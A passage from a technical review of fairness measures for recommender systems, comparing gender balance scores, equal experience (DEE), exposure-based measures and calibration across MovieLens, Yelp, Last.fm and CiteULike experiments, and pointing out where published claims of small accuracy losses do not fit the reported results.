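| Yelp | Matrix factorisation | 0.036 | 0.016 | 0.121 | 0.077 |
| Yelp | VAE-CF | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.099 | 0.096 |
| Yelp | NeuMF | 0.059 | 0.031 | 0.179 | 0.112 |

The penalty reduced imbalance in all nine tests, but its effect on ranking accuracy, measured by NDCG, varied widely. For NeuMF on MovieLens 100K, imbalance fell by 81 per cent and NDCG by only 4 per cent. For matrix factorisation on MovieLens 1M, imbalance fell by 35 per cent and NDCG by 24 per cent. On Yelp, two of the three models lost more than a third of their NDCG, although the imbalance was small to begin with. Kheya and colleagues describe the loss of performance as minimal, which does not fit the larger losses. NDCG rose slightly in one test, NeuMF on MovieLens 1M, and they suggest that the penalty can reduce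 overfitting. In the same test, however, the share of users with at least one hit in their top 50 fell from 91 to 83 per cent.

Kheya and colleagues also tested whether reducing value unfairness would balance the categories. They trained matrix factorisation with Yao and Huang's value penalty and computed the gender balance score. On MovieLens 1M the score was 0.131, lower than for plain matrix factorisation (0.178) but higher than with the category penalty (0.116). On MovieLens 100K it was 0.053, nearly twice the plain model's 0.029. These comparisons do not isolate the penalty's effect, because the model with the value penalty minimised squared error while the others learned to rank chosen items above unchosen ones. But they show that a model trained to reduce value unfairness can still recommend different genres to women and men.

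Hiding gender from the model did not balance the categories either. Another method in the comparison trains user vectors so that a second model cannot predict sensitive attributes such as gender from them. It produced more imbalance than plain matrix factorisation on all three datasets, reaching 0.259 on MovieLens 1M. Kheya and colleagues suspect that on Yelp the method trained for too long and overfitted the data.

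### What the gender balance score leaves out

Kheya and colleagues treat any score well above zero as evidence of discrimination, but the score does not account for users' own choices. Taturyan and colleagues report which films women and men in MovieLens 1M later rated, counting only films that belong to exactly one of six genres. Romance made up 40 per cent of women's later ratings and 28 per cent of men's, and the shares for the other five genres differed by 3 to 5 percentage points each. The six differences add up to a score of 0.30. A recommender that predicted these choices perfectly would therefore look biased, and it would have to depart from them to score zero. This score is not directly comparable with the 0.178 for matrix factorisation, which covers all 18 genres.

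The score also does not depend on whether the items suit the people who see them. A recommender could match the shares by giving men romances they will not enjoy, or by giving women fewer of the romances they would enjoy. The second happened when Taturyan and colleagues tested Kheya's penalty on MovieLens 1M. The penalty halved the benefit women got from romances, which closed the gap between women and men in how well the recommender served them with the genre. Increasing the weight of the penalty lowered accuracy further without narrowing the largest gap between genres.

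Taturyan and colleagues propose comparing accuracy within each category instead. They split each user's NDCG into one part per category and require both groups to have the same average for each part. This would reveal the cancelling gaps on the simulated job site. Equally poor recommendations for both groups would also meet this requirement, so the researchers add a minimum level of service for each category.

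The paper's approach does not help a group with no recorded interest in a category. If no woman has a record of choosing science, science contributes nothing to women's NDCG, whatever the recommender shows them. The only way to make the two averages equal is to stop showing men the science courses they want. The paper also describes a version that compares only users with a recorded interest in the category, but this would leave these women out. Neither version rewards a recommender for showing science to a woman who has no record of choosing it.

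The gender balance score reflects this absence if men see science. But because it compares averages, it can be zero whether every woman's list is one-fifth science or a fifth of the women see only science and the rest see none, as long as science fills a fifth of men's lists overall. It is also zero when the recommender shows science to neither women nor men and the other categories match. Cho and colleagues' condition of equal experience rules out that last case because it requires the chance of being recommended to be the same across item categories as well as user groups.

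## Recommendations independent of user group and item category

Cho and colleagues proposed a condition called equal experience. A recommender satisfies it if it is equally likely to recommend an item for every combination of user group and item category. For example, if it recommends 10 per cent of literature courses to the average woman, it must also recommend 10 per cent of science courses to her and 10 per cent of each to the average man.

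### Two weaker conditions

Let R = 1 if the recommender recommends an item to a user, meaning that the predicted score reaches a fixed threshold, and R = 0 if it does not. Two older measures each compare the chance of a recommendation along one dimension:

CVS = |P(R = 1 | science) − P(R = 1 | literature)|

UGF = |P(R = 1 | men) − P(R = 1 | women)|

CVS (Calders and Verwer's discrimination score) compares item categories over all users, while UGF (user-oriented group fairness) compares user groups over all items. The name UGF comes from a 2021 paper, which Taturyan and colleagues cite as comparing how useful recommendations are to each group. The version of UGF here counts all recommendations, whether or not they are useful.

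Cho and colleagues use an example with six users and six items to show that both measures can miss complete segregation. In the version below, 1 marks a recommendation.

| | Literature 1 | Literature 2 | Literature 3 | Science 1 | Science 2 | Science 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Man 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
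| Man 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Man 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Literature and science each receive 9 of a possible 18 recommendations, so CVS is zero. Women and men also receive 9 of a possible 18 each, so UGF is zero. Yet no woman is recommended a science course, and no man is recommended a literature course.

### DER and DEE

To detect this pattern, a measure has to look at each group and category together. Cho and colleagues first define equalised recommendation, which requires the chance of a recommendation to be the same for every category within each user group. Their measure of the departure from it, DER, is

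DER = Σ over g and c of |P(R = 1 | g) − P(R = 1 | g, c)|

where g runs over the user groups and c over the item categories. In the table, each gender has an overall chance of 0.5, and the chance within a category is either 1 or 0. Each of the four terms is therefore 0.5 and DER is 2.

DER has a gap of its own. If a recommender recommended every course to men and none to women, the chance would not vary by category within either gender, so DER would be zero. Equal experience closes this gap by comparing every combination with the overall chance:

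DEE = Σ over g and c of |P(R = 1) − P(R = 1 | g, c)|

DEE is 2 for the table (4 × 0.5) and also 2 for the recommender that serves only men. Dividing DEE by the number of combinations gives the average distance from the overall chance. With two genders and two categories, a DEE of 0.2 means an average distance of 5 percentage points. DEE adds one term per combination, so scores based on different numbers of groups or categories are not comparable.

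### Why one condition is enough

Cho and colleagues want four kinds of independence at once. A recommendation should be independent of the item's category, of the user's group, of the category within each group, and of the group within each category. They show that equal experience implies all four, using mutual information, a quantity from information theory. For a recommendation R and some other variable Z, it is

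I(R; Z) = Σ P(r, z) log₂ [ P(r, z) / (P(r) P(z)) ]

This is the number of bits of information that Z provides about R. It is never negative, and it is zero only when R and Z are independent. With G for user group and C for item category, the chain rule splits the total in two ways:

I(R; G, C) = I(R; C) + I(R; G | C) = I(R; G) + I(R; C | G)

If the left side is zero, all four terms on the right must be zero, because none can be negative. In the table of six users, gender alone provides no information about whether a course is recommended, and neither does category alone. Together they determine it completely and so provide one bit of information. The chain rule gives 1 = 0 + 1 whichever of the two variables comes first.

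Cho and colleagues list the covariance between the predicted score and the pair of group labels as an alternative to DEE. Like CVS and UGF, this measure would miss the dependence in the table, because the predicted score has zero covariance with both gender and category.

### Training with a DEE penalty

The recommender is trained to minimise

(1 − λ) × (squared prediction error) + λ × DEE

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Gradient descent, the usual training method, needs to know how a small change in each prediction affects this total. The threshold makes that impossible for DEE itself. If a film needs three stars to count as recommended, raising its prediction from 2.80 to 2.81 changes no recommendation, so DEE stays the same. At exactly three stars, the recommendation switches on all at once.

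Kernel density estimation replaces this jump with a steep slope. It treats each prediction as a narrow bell curve and counts the part of the curve above the threshold:

P(R = 1) ≈ average of F((τ − r̂) / h)

Here r̂ is the predicted rating, τ is the threshold, h is the width of the curve, and F(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Cho and colleagues set h to 0.01. With a threshold of three stars, a prediction of 2.99 counts as 0.16 of a recommendation, 3.00 as 0.50 and 3.01 as 0.84. They apply the same formula to each combination of group and category, and round off the absolute value's sharp corner at zero.

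The curve is so narrow that a prediction more than a few hundredths of a star from the threshold has almost no effect on the gradient. The penalty therefore works mainly by moving borderline predictions across the threshold. It also increased training time on MovieLens 1M from 7 seconds to 87.

### Simulated students with equal and unequal tastes

How much accuracy is lost depends heavily on whether the groups really have different tastes. Cho and colleagues simulated 600 students, half of them women, and 400 courses, half science and half literature. Each student copied a random one of ten taste profiles for their gender. Ratings were +1 for like and −1 for dislike.

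In one set of simulations, every student liked about 40 per cent of the courses in each category, but the data contained far fewer ratings of the category that went against the stereotype. In the other set, the data contained 20 per cent of the ratings in each category, but students liked fewer courses in the category that went against the stereotype.

| Courses liked, stereotyped / other category | Ratings recorded, stereotyped / other category | RMSE without penalty | RMSE with penalty | DEE without penalty | DEE with penalty |
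|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 40% | 20% / 1% | 0.889 | 0.902 | 0.120 | 0.003 |
| 40% / 40% | 20% / 3% | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.078 | 0.005 |
| 40% / 30% | 20% / 20% | 0.058 | 0.453 | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 40% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 0.060 | 0.613 | 0.379 | 0.012 |
| 40% / 10% | 20% / 20% | 0.084 | 0.682 | 0.586 | 0.012 |

When tastes were equal, the penalty removed nearly all of the DEE and raised the error by less than 3 per cent. But the ordinary model had little accuracy to lose, because its RMSE of 0.889 (first row) was not much better than the RMSE of about 0.98 from predicting the average rating every time.

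When tastes differed, the error rose roughly eightfold or more. Cho and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minor. That fits the first two rows but not the other three, which appear in an appendix.

Some of this loss of accuracy was unavoidable. In the last row, the students' true tastes give a DEE of 4 × 0.15 = 0.6, almost exactly what the ordinary model produced. To equalise the rates, even a perfect predictor would have to put 15 per cent of its predictions on the wrong side of the threshold, giving an RMSE of at least √0.15, or 0.39. The penalised model's RMSE was 0.68, considerably above that minimum but below the 0.87 that would come from always predicting the average.

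### Films and music

Cho and colleagues divided genres in MovieLens 1M into those that men prefer (action, crime, film noir and war) and those that women prefer (children's films, fantasy, musicals and romance). They counted a film as recommended if its predicted rating was at least three stars. They trained matrix factorisation without a penalty and with each of five penalties, including one for value unfairness, the difference between the two genders' signed prediction errors.

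| Penalty | RMSE | DEE | Value unfairness | UGF | CVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.854 | 0.245 | 0.323 | 0.006 | 0.129 |
| DEE | 0.864 | 0.001 | 0.294 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| DER | 0.853 | 0.011 | 0.333 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Value unfairness | 0.853 | 0.366 | 0.094 | 0.026 | 0.139 |
| UGF | 0.855 | 0.249 | 0.329 | 0.000 | 0.136 |
| CVS | 0.855 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

The DEE penalty almost eliminated the departure from equal experience and raised the error by about 1 per cent. The DER penalty achieved most of that reduction without measurably increasing the error. Training for value fairness made the errors much more equal but raised DEE by half, so reducing one inequality can increase the other.

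The table also suggests that gender had little to do with the original DEE score. If a recommender favours one category by the same amount for everybody, DEE is exactly twice CVS. Here, twice CVS is 0.258, close to the DEE of 0.245. Penalising CVS alone, which takes no account of gender, reduced DEE to 0.072. The recorded ratings are consistent with this. Cho and colleagues estimate that men liked 63 per cent of the films they rated in the "male" genres and 52 per cent in the "female" ones, while women liked 62 and 60 per cent. Both genders liked the "male" genres more often, and the penalty probably worked largely by evening out the two sets of genres for everyone.

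For Last.fm, the researchers sampled 5,000 women and 5,000 men and compared hip-hop, a genre men prefer, with musicals, a genre women prefer. The DEE penalty cut DEE from 0.084 to 0.008 but raised RMSE from 0.672 to 0.689, on a scale from −1 to +1, and value unfairness from 0.230 to 0.278. Training for value fairness again increased DEE, to 0.146.

On this dataset, the original DEE was close to twice UGF (0.081), the value it would have if the model predicted more likes for one gender in every item category. Neither dataset is therefore a strong real-world example of the crossed pattern in the six-by-six table, although the penalty would also act on that pattern.

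The results do not depend on matrix factorisation. With an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs each user's ratings, the penalty reduced DEE from 0.248 to 0.012 on MovieLens and from 0.100 to 0.002 on Last.fm. The error rose by less than 2 per cent in both cases.

### What a DEE of zero allows

Like the gender balance score, DEE compares averages, so it can be zero even when individuals see very little variety, for example if half of each gender sees only literature and the other half only science. Rampisela describes a separate idea, subject fairness, which puts more weight on giving each user a varied list than on variety across all users.

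The choice of categories can also hide differences. If action and war films share a category, a recommender could show women no action films and enough extra war films to keep the category's total the same. DEE can handle any number of categories, but with more categories, there are fewer items from which to estimate each category's rate.

Equal experience also requires labels for both users and items. A service that does not know its users' gender cannot calculate DEE for women and men. Cho and colleagues leave a version without such labels to future work. Item labels can also be scarce, as genre labels are for Last.fm artists.

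A recommender that chose items at random would have a DEE of about zero, so DEE is useful only alongside a measure of whether people want the items they are shown.

### Taking preferences into account

*Intersectional Two-sided Fairness in Recommendation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how equal experience can conflict with what people want. A service recommends one film to each of 100 men and 100 women. Ninety of the men prefer horror and ten prefer romance, and the numbers are reversed for the women. If the service shows horror to every man and romance to every woman, it satisfies 90 per cent of each gender but fails everyone whose taste is unusual for their gender.

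With one film in each genre, this stereotyped service has a DEE of 2. A service that gave all 200 people the genre they prefer would still have a DEE of 1.6. To reach zero, the service would have to show romance to half the men and horror to half the women, so at least 40 men and 40 women would get a film they did not want.

Cho and colleagues offer a variant that avoids this by conditioning on true preference. Let L = 1 if the user likes the item and L = 0 if not. The variant requires the chance of a recommendation to be the same in every combination of group and category among the items people like, and again among those they do not. Its measure is

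Σ over l, g and c of |P(R = 1 | L = l) − P(R = 1 | L = l, g, c)|

The service that gives everyone the right genre now scores 0, and the stereotyped service scores 4. Men who like romance must be as likely to see it as women who like it, but the service need not show romance equally often to men and women overall.

On MovieLens, a penalty based on this variant cut the conditional measure from 0.349 to 0.028 and raised the RMSE only from 0.854 to 0.858. It also lowered DEE to 0.145. The original DEE penalty reduced the conditional measure only to 0.301, so equalising how often the model recommends each kind of film did little to equalise the chance that people see the films they like.

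However, a service can calculate the variant only from recorded ratings, so, like the within-category comparison of Taturyan and colleagues, it does not help a group with no recorded interest in a category. It also treats ratings as true preferences, even where a stereotype has influenced them. The original condition does not depend on ratings in this way, which is its main advantage when ratings are missing or influenced by stereotypes.

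For items that people like, the variant amounts to requiring that the recommender find the same share of them, called recall, in every combination of user group and item category. Wang and colleagues measured recall in top-20 lists for children's and horror films on MovieLens. Average recall was nearly equal, at 0.51 for women and 0.50 for men, but it was lower for people whose tastes ran against the stereotype. Among people who went on to watch horror films, recall on those films was 0.41 for women and 0.48 for men. For children's films, it was 0.52 for women and 0.47 for men.

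Equal experience and equal recall both require equality between categories as well as between user groups. Taturyan and colleagues drop the requirement of equality between categories and compare women with men within each category. When they tested Wang and colleagues' training method on six MovieLens genres, the benefit to users fell by 21 per cent for science fiction and rose by 51 per cent for horror, where the gap between women and men widened. Requiring equality between categories can therefore shift quality from one genre to another without making the genders more equal.

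People may also prefer recommendations that reflect gender differences. Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025), in *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations*, asked 800 people to choose courses they liked from an adult-education catalogue and then rate personal recommendations. Half received recommendations from an ordinary model and half from one designed to remove the influence of gender. Women, who were the majority group, rated the ordinary recommendations significantly higher, while men showed no preference. Participants were slightly more favourable to the adjusted recommendations when they had gender bias explained to them beforehand, but not to a statistically significant degree.

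Krause and colleagues did not test a DEE penalty, and people's satisfaction with a list of courses does not show which courses would have benefited them most. But the result suggests that a service could make its recommendations more equal yet leave some of the people it meant to help less satisfied.

### Top-K lists and ranking quality

A threshold of three stars is lenient for MovieLens, where the average rating was above 3.4 in all five genres that Yao and Huang examined. Many films that count as recommended would never reach a list of ten. Cho and colleagues therefore also calculated DEE by counting a film as recommended (R = 1) only if it was on the user's top-K list, with K from 10 to 200. They raised the training threshold to four stars. The penalty reduced DEE in these lists, while the ordinary model's DEE rose as the lists became longer.

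That rise is hard to interpret because the highest possible score also grows with the length of the list. Suppose the catalogue has 3,900 films, half in each category, and women's lists contain only one category and men's lists only the other. DEE is then about 0.01 for lists of 10 films and 0.21 for lists of 200, although the separation is complete in both cases.

Cho and colleagues report no measure of ranking quality for these lists, such as precision or NDCG, so the experiment does not show how well the films suited the people who received them. RMSE is a poor substitute because errors that barely raise it can still change the order of the films. In the main MovieLens experiment, RMSE rose from 0.854 to 0.864, the same increase that would result from adding random errors with a standard deviation of 0.13 stars to every prediction. Errors of that size are large enough to reorder films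 whose predicted ratings differ by a tenth of a star.

A related penalty did reduce ranking quality. When Kheya and colleagues penalised genre imbalance in matrix factorisation on the same dataset, NDCG fell, and the share of users with at least one hit in their top 50 fell from 85 to 81 per cent.

### A different use of mutual information

Amigó, Deldjoo and colleagues, in *A Unifying and General Account of Fairness Measurement in Recommender Systems*, also use independence to define fairness, but between different variables. They treat exposure as a fixed total that the recommender divides among combinations of user group and item category. If P(g, c) is the share that goes to one combination, the dependence is

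Σ over g and c of P(g, c) log₂ [ P(g, c) / (P(g) P(c)) ]

In the six-by-six table, half of all exposure is literature shown to women and half is science shown to men, so the dependence is one bit, the same as in the calculation based on equal experience. The two approaches differ when a recommender shows everyone only literature. Knowing a user's gender then doesn't help predict the category they see, so the dependence is zero, but DEE is 2 because science is never recommended.

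Amigó and colleagues found a similar case on CiteULike, a site where researchers saved academic papers. A factorisation model trained to rank items scored the same as a baseline that showed everyone the most popular papers. The dependence between user groups and item groups was 0.000, but the inequality of exposure between item groups was 1.000, the maximum for two groups. The framework measures dependence and inequality separately, so a service can require independence from user group without requiring equal exposure for every category. DEE combines the two measures in one number.

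The framework can also replace user groups with individual users, which reveals differences that group averages hide. For another factorisation model on CiteULike, the dependence was only 0.009 between user groups and item groups but 0.152 between individual users and item groups. Individuals received much more specialised lists than the group averages suggest. Some of the dependence for individuals was due to chance, since even random lists scored 0.091.

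In a simulation with 100 users and 100 items, Amigó and colleagues also removed most of the group dependence without retraining. They started with a ranking based on users' true preferences and divided each score by the total interest of the user's group in the item's category. The dependence fell from 0.014 to 0.001. The usefulness of the recommendations fell from 0.292 to 0.279, compared with 0.221 for a random ranking. The loss of usefulness was small, but the ranking had little group dependence to begin with, and a real service would have to estimate the preferences that the simulation supplied.

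## Measuring exposure against a target

The gender balance score compares two groups' exposure with each other. Another approach sets a target for how much exposure each group should get to each category and measures how far the recommender departs from it. In *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 160 publications and found that researchers often express fairness goals as a target of this kind. Most of the publications did not explain which moral claim they were addressing or who was making it. Setting a target involves making such a claim, because the target determines which differences in exposure count as errors.

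### Four possible targets

Suppose a site offers 300 courses, 90 in science and 210 in literature. One student has taken 20 courses, two of them in science. Forty of the courses she has not taken would suit her equally well, and eight of those are in science.

| Target | Science courses on a list of ten |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for both categories | 5 |
| Each category's share of the catalogue | 3 |
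| Each category's share of her history | 1 |
| Equal exposure for equally relevant courses | 2 on average |

A list with two science courses has too few by the first two targets and too many by the third.

Equal shares depend on how the service defines its categories. If it split science into physics and biology, each of the three categories would get a third of the list, and science as a whole would rise from a half to two-thirds. Catalogue shares depend on what the service stocks, so a site with hardly any science courses could meet the target by showing hardly any. Equal experience (a DEE of zero) implies the catalogue-share target, because it gives every category the same chance per item.

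Using history shares as the target assumes that the student's past choices are a guide to what she wants, even if the site rarely showed her science. The fourth target avoids this assumption, but it requires the service to know which courses would suit her, including those she has never seen.

### Expected exposure

To compare exposure with a target, researchers need a model of how users browse. In one such model, attention shrinks by a constant factor γ, called patience, with each step down the list, so rank r has an exposure of γ^(r−1). With γ = 0.8, the first four ranks have exposures of 1, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51.

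A second model accounts for users who stop once they find something suitable. If half of users stop at a suitable course in first place, the exposure of second place falls from 0.80 to 0.40. A science course listed below several suitable literature courses would therefore get much less exposure than it would if exposure depended on rank alone.

Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, use these models to define the fourth target. Their principle is that equally relevant items should have equal exposure in expectation, meaning on average over repeated rankings for the same need. A fixed ranking cannot satisfy this, because one of two equally relevant items has to come first. A ranking that varies at random can. If m items are relevant and a perfect recommender shuffles them among the top m places, each one has an expected exposure of

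(1 − γᵐ) / (m(1 − γ))

With four relevant items and γ = 0.8, that is 0.738, the average of the four exposures above.

Diaz and colleagues measure the departure from the target by adding up the squared differences over all items. If εᵢ is an item's expected exposure and ε*ᵢ its target, then

Σ (εᵢ − ε*ᵢ)² = Σ εᵢ² − 2 Σ εᵢε*ᵢ + Σ ε*ᵢ²

The first term measures how unevenly the recommender distributes exposure, and the second measures how much of the exposure goes to relevant items. The third is the same for every recommender. A fixed list with all the relevant items at the top does as well as possible on the second term, but it does as badly on the first as a fixed list with those items at the bottom. Shuffling the whole catalogue minimises the first term but mostly shows people irrelevant items.

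When relevance has several grades, the target puts every item of a higher grade above every item of a lower one. Suppose 20 literature courses suit a student very well and five science courses suit her slightly less. With γ = 0.8, the target exposure is 0.247 for each literature course and 0.008 for each science course, so a small difference in relevance leads to about 30 times as much exposure. Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that a subtopic or group of authors whose items have lower grades will be under-exposed, and suggest that a different target may be more appropriate in such cases.

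### Six measures for users, items and groups

Diaz and colleagues consider groups of items but not groups of users. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to both. Its six measures have two-letter names. The first letter stands for individual users (I), groups of users (G) or all users together (A), and the second for individual items (I) or groups of items (G).

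Let Eᵤᵢ be the expected exposure of item i to user u, and E*ᵤᵢ its target. The most detailed measure is

II-F = average over all users u and items i of (Eᵤᵢ − E*ᵤᵢ)²

The measure closest to the subject of user groups and item categories is

GG-F = average over all user groups g and item categories c of [average over users u in g and items i in c of (Eᵤᵢ − E*ᵤᵢ)]²

II-F squares each difference before averaging, so every departure from the target adds to the score. GG-F first averages the differences within each combination of group and category, so too much exposure for one woman can cancel out too little for another. The other four measures also average before squaring, but over different sets of users and items. For each of the six, a score of zero means exposure matches the target at that measure's level of detail.

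Wu and colleagues illustrate the measures with two men, two women and four jobs, two of them high-paid and two low-paid. All four jobs suit all four people equally. The site shows one job at a time, so the target is to show each person each job with probability 0.25. In all six cases below, the site shows each person only two of the jobs, with probability 0.5 each.

| What the site shows | II-F | IG-F | GI-F | GG-F | AI-F | AG-F |
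|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person sees one high-paid and one low-paid job, and each gender sees all four between them | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In each gender, one person sees only high-paid jobs and the other only low-paid ones | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Men see one high-paid and one low-paid job, and women see the other two | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone sees the same high-paid job and the same low-paid job | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
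| Men see only high-paid jobs and women only low-paid ones | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone sees only high-paid jobs | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

II-F is 0.0625 in every row because each exposure is either 0.5 or 0, so it differs from the target by 0.25, and 0.25² = 0.0625. In the first row, women's average exposure to high-paid jobs is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, which equals the target. The other three combinations of user group and job group also average 0.25, so GG-F is zero. In the fifth row, women's average exposure to high-paid jobs is 0 and men's is 0.5. All four combinations differ from the target by 0.25, so GG-F is 0.0625.

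GG-F is as high in the sixth row, where women and men see the same jobs, as it is in the fifth. AG-F distinguishes the two cases. When the user groups are equally large, subtracting AG-F from GG-F gives the part of the departure from the target that differs between groups, which is 0.0625 in the fifth row and 0 in the sixth. An auditor who reported only GG-F could mistake a general shortage of low-paid jobs for a gender difference.

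Wu and colleagues then compared the measures on MovieLens 1M, using 105 systems made from 15 recommendation models with seven levels of random variation each. They ranked the systems from best to worst by each measure and calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings. II-F generally had a low correlation with the other five measures, so a system that does well for individual pairings of users and films may do badly for groups.

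GG-F correlated strongly with AG-F, and the correlation was stronger when users were grouped by gender than by age. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of groups. The stronger correlation also fits the DEE results on the same dataset, where most of the departure came from differences between genres that applied to both genders.

The best model also depended on the measure. Wu and colleagues summarised how well each of five models combined relevance with even exposure as random variation increased. SLIM, which scores items by their similarity to those a user has already chosen, ranked first for II-F and last for GG-F.

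### Calibration to a user's own history

Calibration uses the third target. A recommender is calibrated for a user if each category has the same share of the user's list as of the user's history. Harald Steck proposed this condition in 2018. Ahn and Lin (2023), in *Break Out of a Pigeonhole*, restate the measure of miscalibration as

D(p‖q) = Σ over c of p(c) log [p(c) / q(c)]

where p(c) is the share of category c in the user's history and q(c) its share of the recommendations. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two match.

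Take the viewer who watches romance 70 per cent of the time and action 30 per cent. With natural logarithms, the scores for four possible lists are:

| Romance on the list | Action on the list | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0% | Infinite |

The second and third lists both miss the target by 20 percentage points, but the third scores almost twice as high because it cuts action, the smaller interest, to a third of its share in the user's history. A list with no action gets an infinite score. Researchers avoid this by mixing a small fraction of the history's shares into the list's shares. With 1 per cent mixed in, the all-romance list scores 1.13.

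Calibration therefore keeps more popular interests from crowding out a user's minor ones. It applies to each user separately, so a shortage of action films for one viewer cannot cancel out a surplus for another, as it can in DEE or GG-F.

Calibration never introduces a new interest. If a student has taken only literature courses, then p(science) is zero and science contributes nothing to the sum. A list of ten literature courses scores zero, the best possible score, while replacing one of them with a science course raises the score to 0.11. A recommender could be perfectly calibrated for every woman and still show science to none of them, and any attempt to change this would count as a calibration error.

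### Separating miscalibration, bias and stereotype

Two recommenders can be equally miscalibrated for different reasons. One might show everybody too much action, while another might give each user a list closer to the average user's taste. Ahn and Lin propose separate measures for these two effects. System-level bias is D(P̄‖Q̄), where P̄ is the average of all users' histories and Q̄ the average of their lists. The stereotype score is

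1 − (average distance of users' lists from Q̄) / (average distance of users' histories from P̄)

where distance is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. A score of 0 means that lists differ from the average as much as histories do, and 1 means that everyone's list has the same mix of categories. A negative score means that the lists differ more than the histories.

For example, say one viewer's history is 70 per cent romance and 30 per cent action, and another's is the reverse. If both get lists that are half romance and half action, bias is 0 and the stereotype score is 1. If their lists are 60/40 and 40/60, the score is 0.76.

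The average here covers all users, so the score can miss gender stereotyping. Suppose every woman's history is 60 per cent romance and every man's is 60 per cent action, and the recommender raises both figures to 90 per cent. The lists are then much further from the overall average than the histories were, which gives a stereotype score of about −21. This negative score suggests the opposite of stereotyping, even though the recommender has exaggerated the difference between women and men. If tastes vary within each gender, calculating the score separately for women and men would show whether each group's lists had become more uniform.

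Ahn and Lin also divide each user's miscalibration into a bias effect and a variance effect:

bias effect = D(p‖Q̄) − D(p‖P̄)

variance effect = D(p‖q) − D(p‖Q̄)

The bias and variance effects add up to the user's miscalibration minus D(p‖P̄), the distance between the user's history and the average one, although the paper presents their sum as the miscalibration itself. Suppose a viewer's history is 70/30, the average history is 50/50, the average list is 40/60 and the viewer's own list is 50/50. The bias effect is +0.10 and the variance effect is −0.10, so their sum is zero, but the viewer's miscalibration is 0.08. The missing term is largest for people with unusual tastes, so comparisons of these effects between typical and atypical users are unreliable. The stereotype score does not depend on this calculation.

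The experiments used MovieLens 1M, counting ratings of four or five stars as likes. That left 5,180 users and 3,526 films. Ahn and Lin trained five methods and examined the top 20 recommendations.

| Method | NDCG | Miscalibration | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based neighbourhood | 0.239 | 2.79 | 0.47 |
| Item-based neighbourhood | 0.275 | 3.87 | 0.22 |
| Factorisation trained on rankings (BPR) | 0.260 | 4.69 | 0.16 |
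| Factorisation with confidence weights (WRMF) | 0.325 | 4.79 | 0.07 |
| NeuMF | 0.289 | 4.42 | 0.12 |

The user-based method had the best calibration, the worst accuracy and by far the highest stereotype score, so a service that selected its model by calibration would have chosen the one that did the most to make people's lists alike. WRMF had the worst calibration, the best accuracy and the lowest stereotype score.

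The formula's treatment of missing genres may explain part of this. MovieLens has 18 genres, and a list of 20 films easily leaves some out. Average scores above 4 suggest that many lists omitted genres their users had watched. If so, the result depends heavily on the small number substituted for zero. A method that gives everybody a little of most genres avoids the penalty for missing genres, even if its lists ignore individual tastes.

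Averaged over the five methods, miscalibration was higher for women than for men and for older users than for younger ones. Older users also had more stereotyped lists under every method, while whether women or men had more stereotyped lists depended on the method. With WRMF, people with unusual tastes had no noticeably higher miscalibration than others, but their lists were more stereotyped and covered a wider range of genres than their histories. Ahn and Lin call this "inflated diversity". More variety on a list may therefore reflect only a failure to capture a specialised taste.

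### Unknown relevance and overlapping categories

The target of equal exposure for equally relevant items requires knowing which items are relevant to each user. In practice, researchers infer this from recorded ratings and count everything else as irrelevant. If a group has no recorded interest in a category, its target exposure to that category is therefore close to zero, and GG-F does not help it. The variant of DEE that takes preferences into account has the same limitation.

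Wu and colleagues recognise that recorded relevance may reflect historical bias. For GG-F, they suggest that it may be reasonable to use random exposure as the target, which is the exposure each item would get if the recommender shuffled the whole catalogue. This replaces the fourth target with the second, catalogue shares. The absence of science from women's lists then counts as a departure from the target, but so does a difference that reflects women's actual preferences.

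Rampisela tested how much missing relevance labels matter by relabelling up to ten items per user as relevant, all from below the top ten, without changing the recommendations. Rescaled II-F generally worsened while some other measures improved, so missing labels can make the same recommender look fairer or less fair depending on the measure. Scores were most stable on MovieLens 10M, where the median user had 46 relevant items in the test data, compared with eight or fewer on the other three datasets.

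Overlapping categories cause a further difficulty. Like Kheya and colleagues, Ahn and Lin divide each film equally among its genres, so ten romantic comedies have the same profile as five pure romances and five pure comedies. A viewer who likes romances and comedies but dislikes romantic comedies could get a perfectly calibrated list of films they do not want. GG-F averages over every item in a category, so a romantic comedy counts fully towards both genres unless the researcher divides it between them.

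### Scores that cannot reach their stated range

II-F has a stated range of 0 to 1, but Rampisela found that recommenders often cannot reach either end. Consider a service that has three courses and recommends two of them in a list, with a patience of 0.8. If two courses suit the user, each has a target exposure of 0.9. A fixed list gives them exposures of 1 and 0.8, so the best possible II-F is (0.1² + 0.1²)/3, or 0.007. If only one course suits the user and the list leaves it out, II-F takes its worst possible value, (1² + 0.8² + 1²)/3, or 0.88.

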